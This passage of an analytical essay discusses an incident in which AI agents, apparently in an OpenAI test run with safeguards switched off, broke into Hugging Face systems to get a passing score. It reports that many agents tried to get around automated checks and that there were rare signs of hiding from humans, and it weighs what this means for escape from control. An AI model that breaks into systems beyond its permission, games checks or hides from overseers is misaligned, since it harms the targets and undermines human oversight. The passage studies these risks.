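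noze makes a more specific objection. It argues that the main lesson isn't about AI, because a few ordinary configuration mistakes turned a limited break-in into a serious one. Human hackers could have used the same mistakes, and Hugging Face could have corrected them without knowing anything about AI. This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats the attack as proof of superhuman ability. But noze also accepts that AI makes such mistakes more costly, because an attacker can now try all of them in one night. Carlini and colleagues expected the same of defences that only make an attack tedious.

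OpenAI points out that it had switched off safeguards so that the test would measure the models' full abilities, and says that the protections on its public products would have flagged the attack as unsafe. That offers some reassurance about the public products, but less about a misaligned AI inside its developer, where staff may test models without those protections.

The attack is strong evidence that a target isn't safe from AI agents just because it isn't worth the effort to attack. It is much weaker evidence that the agents would try to take control. They were trying to get a passing score, and although many tried to get around automated checks, the investigators found only rare and weak signs that they were trying to hide from humans. An AI trying to escape human control would have had a much stronger reason to hide.

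Cotra's view doesn't depend on the agents wanting control. If hundreds of them would break into a company for a test score, they might do something worse for a more valuable goal. The investigation didn't cover how these agents would have behaved in other circumstances, so whether they would have gone further is unknown.
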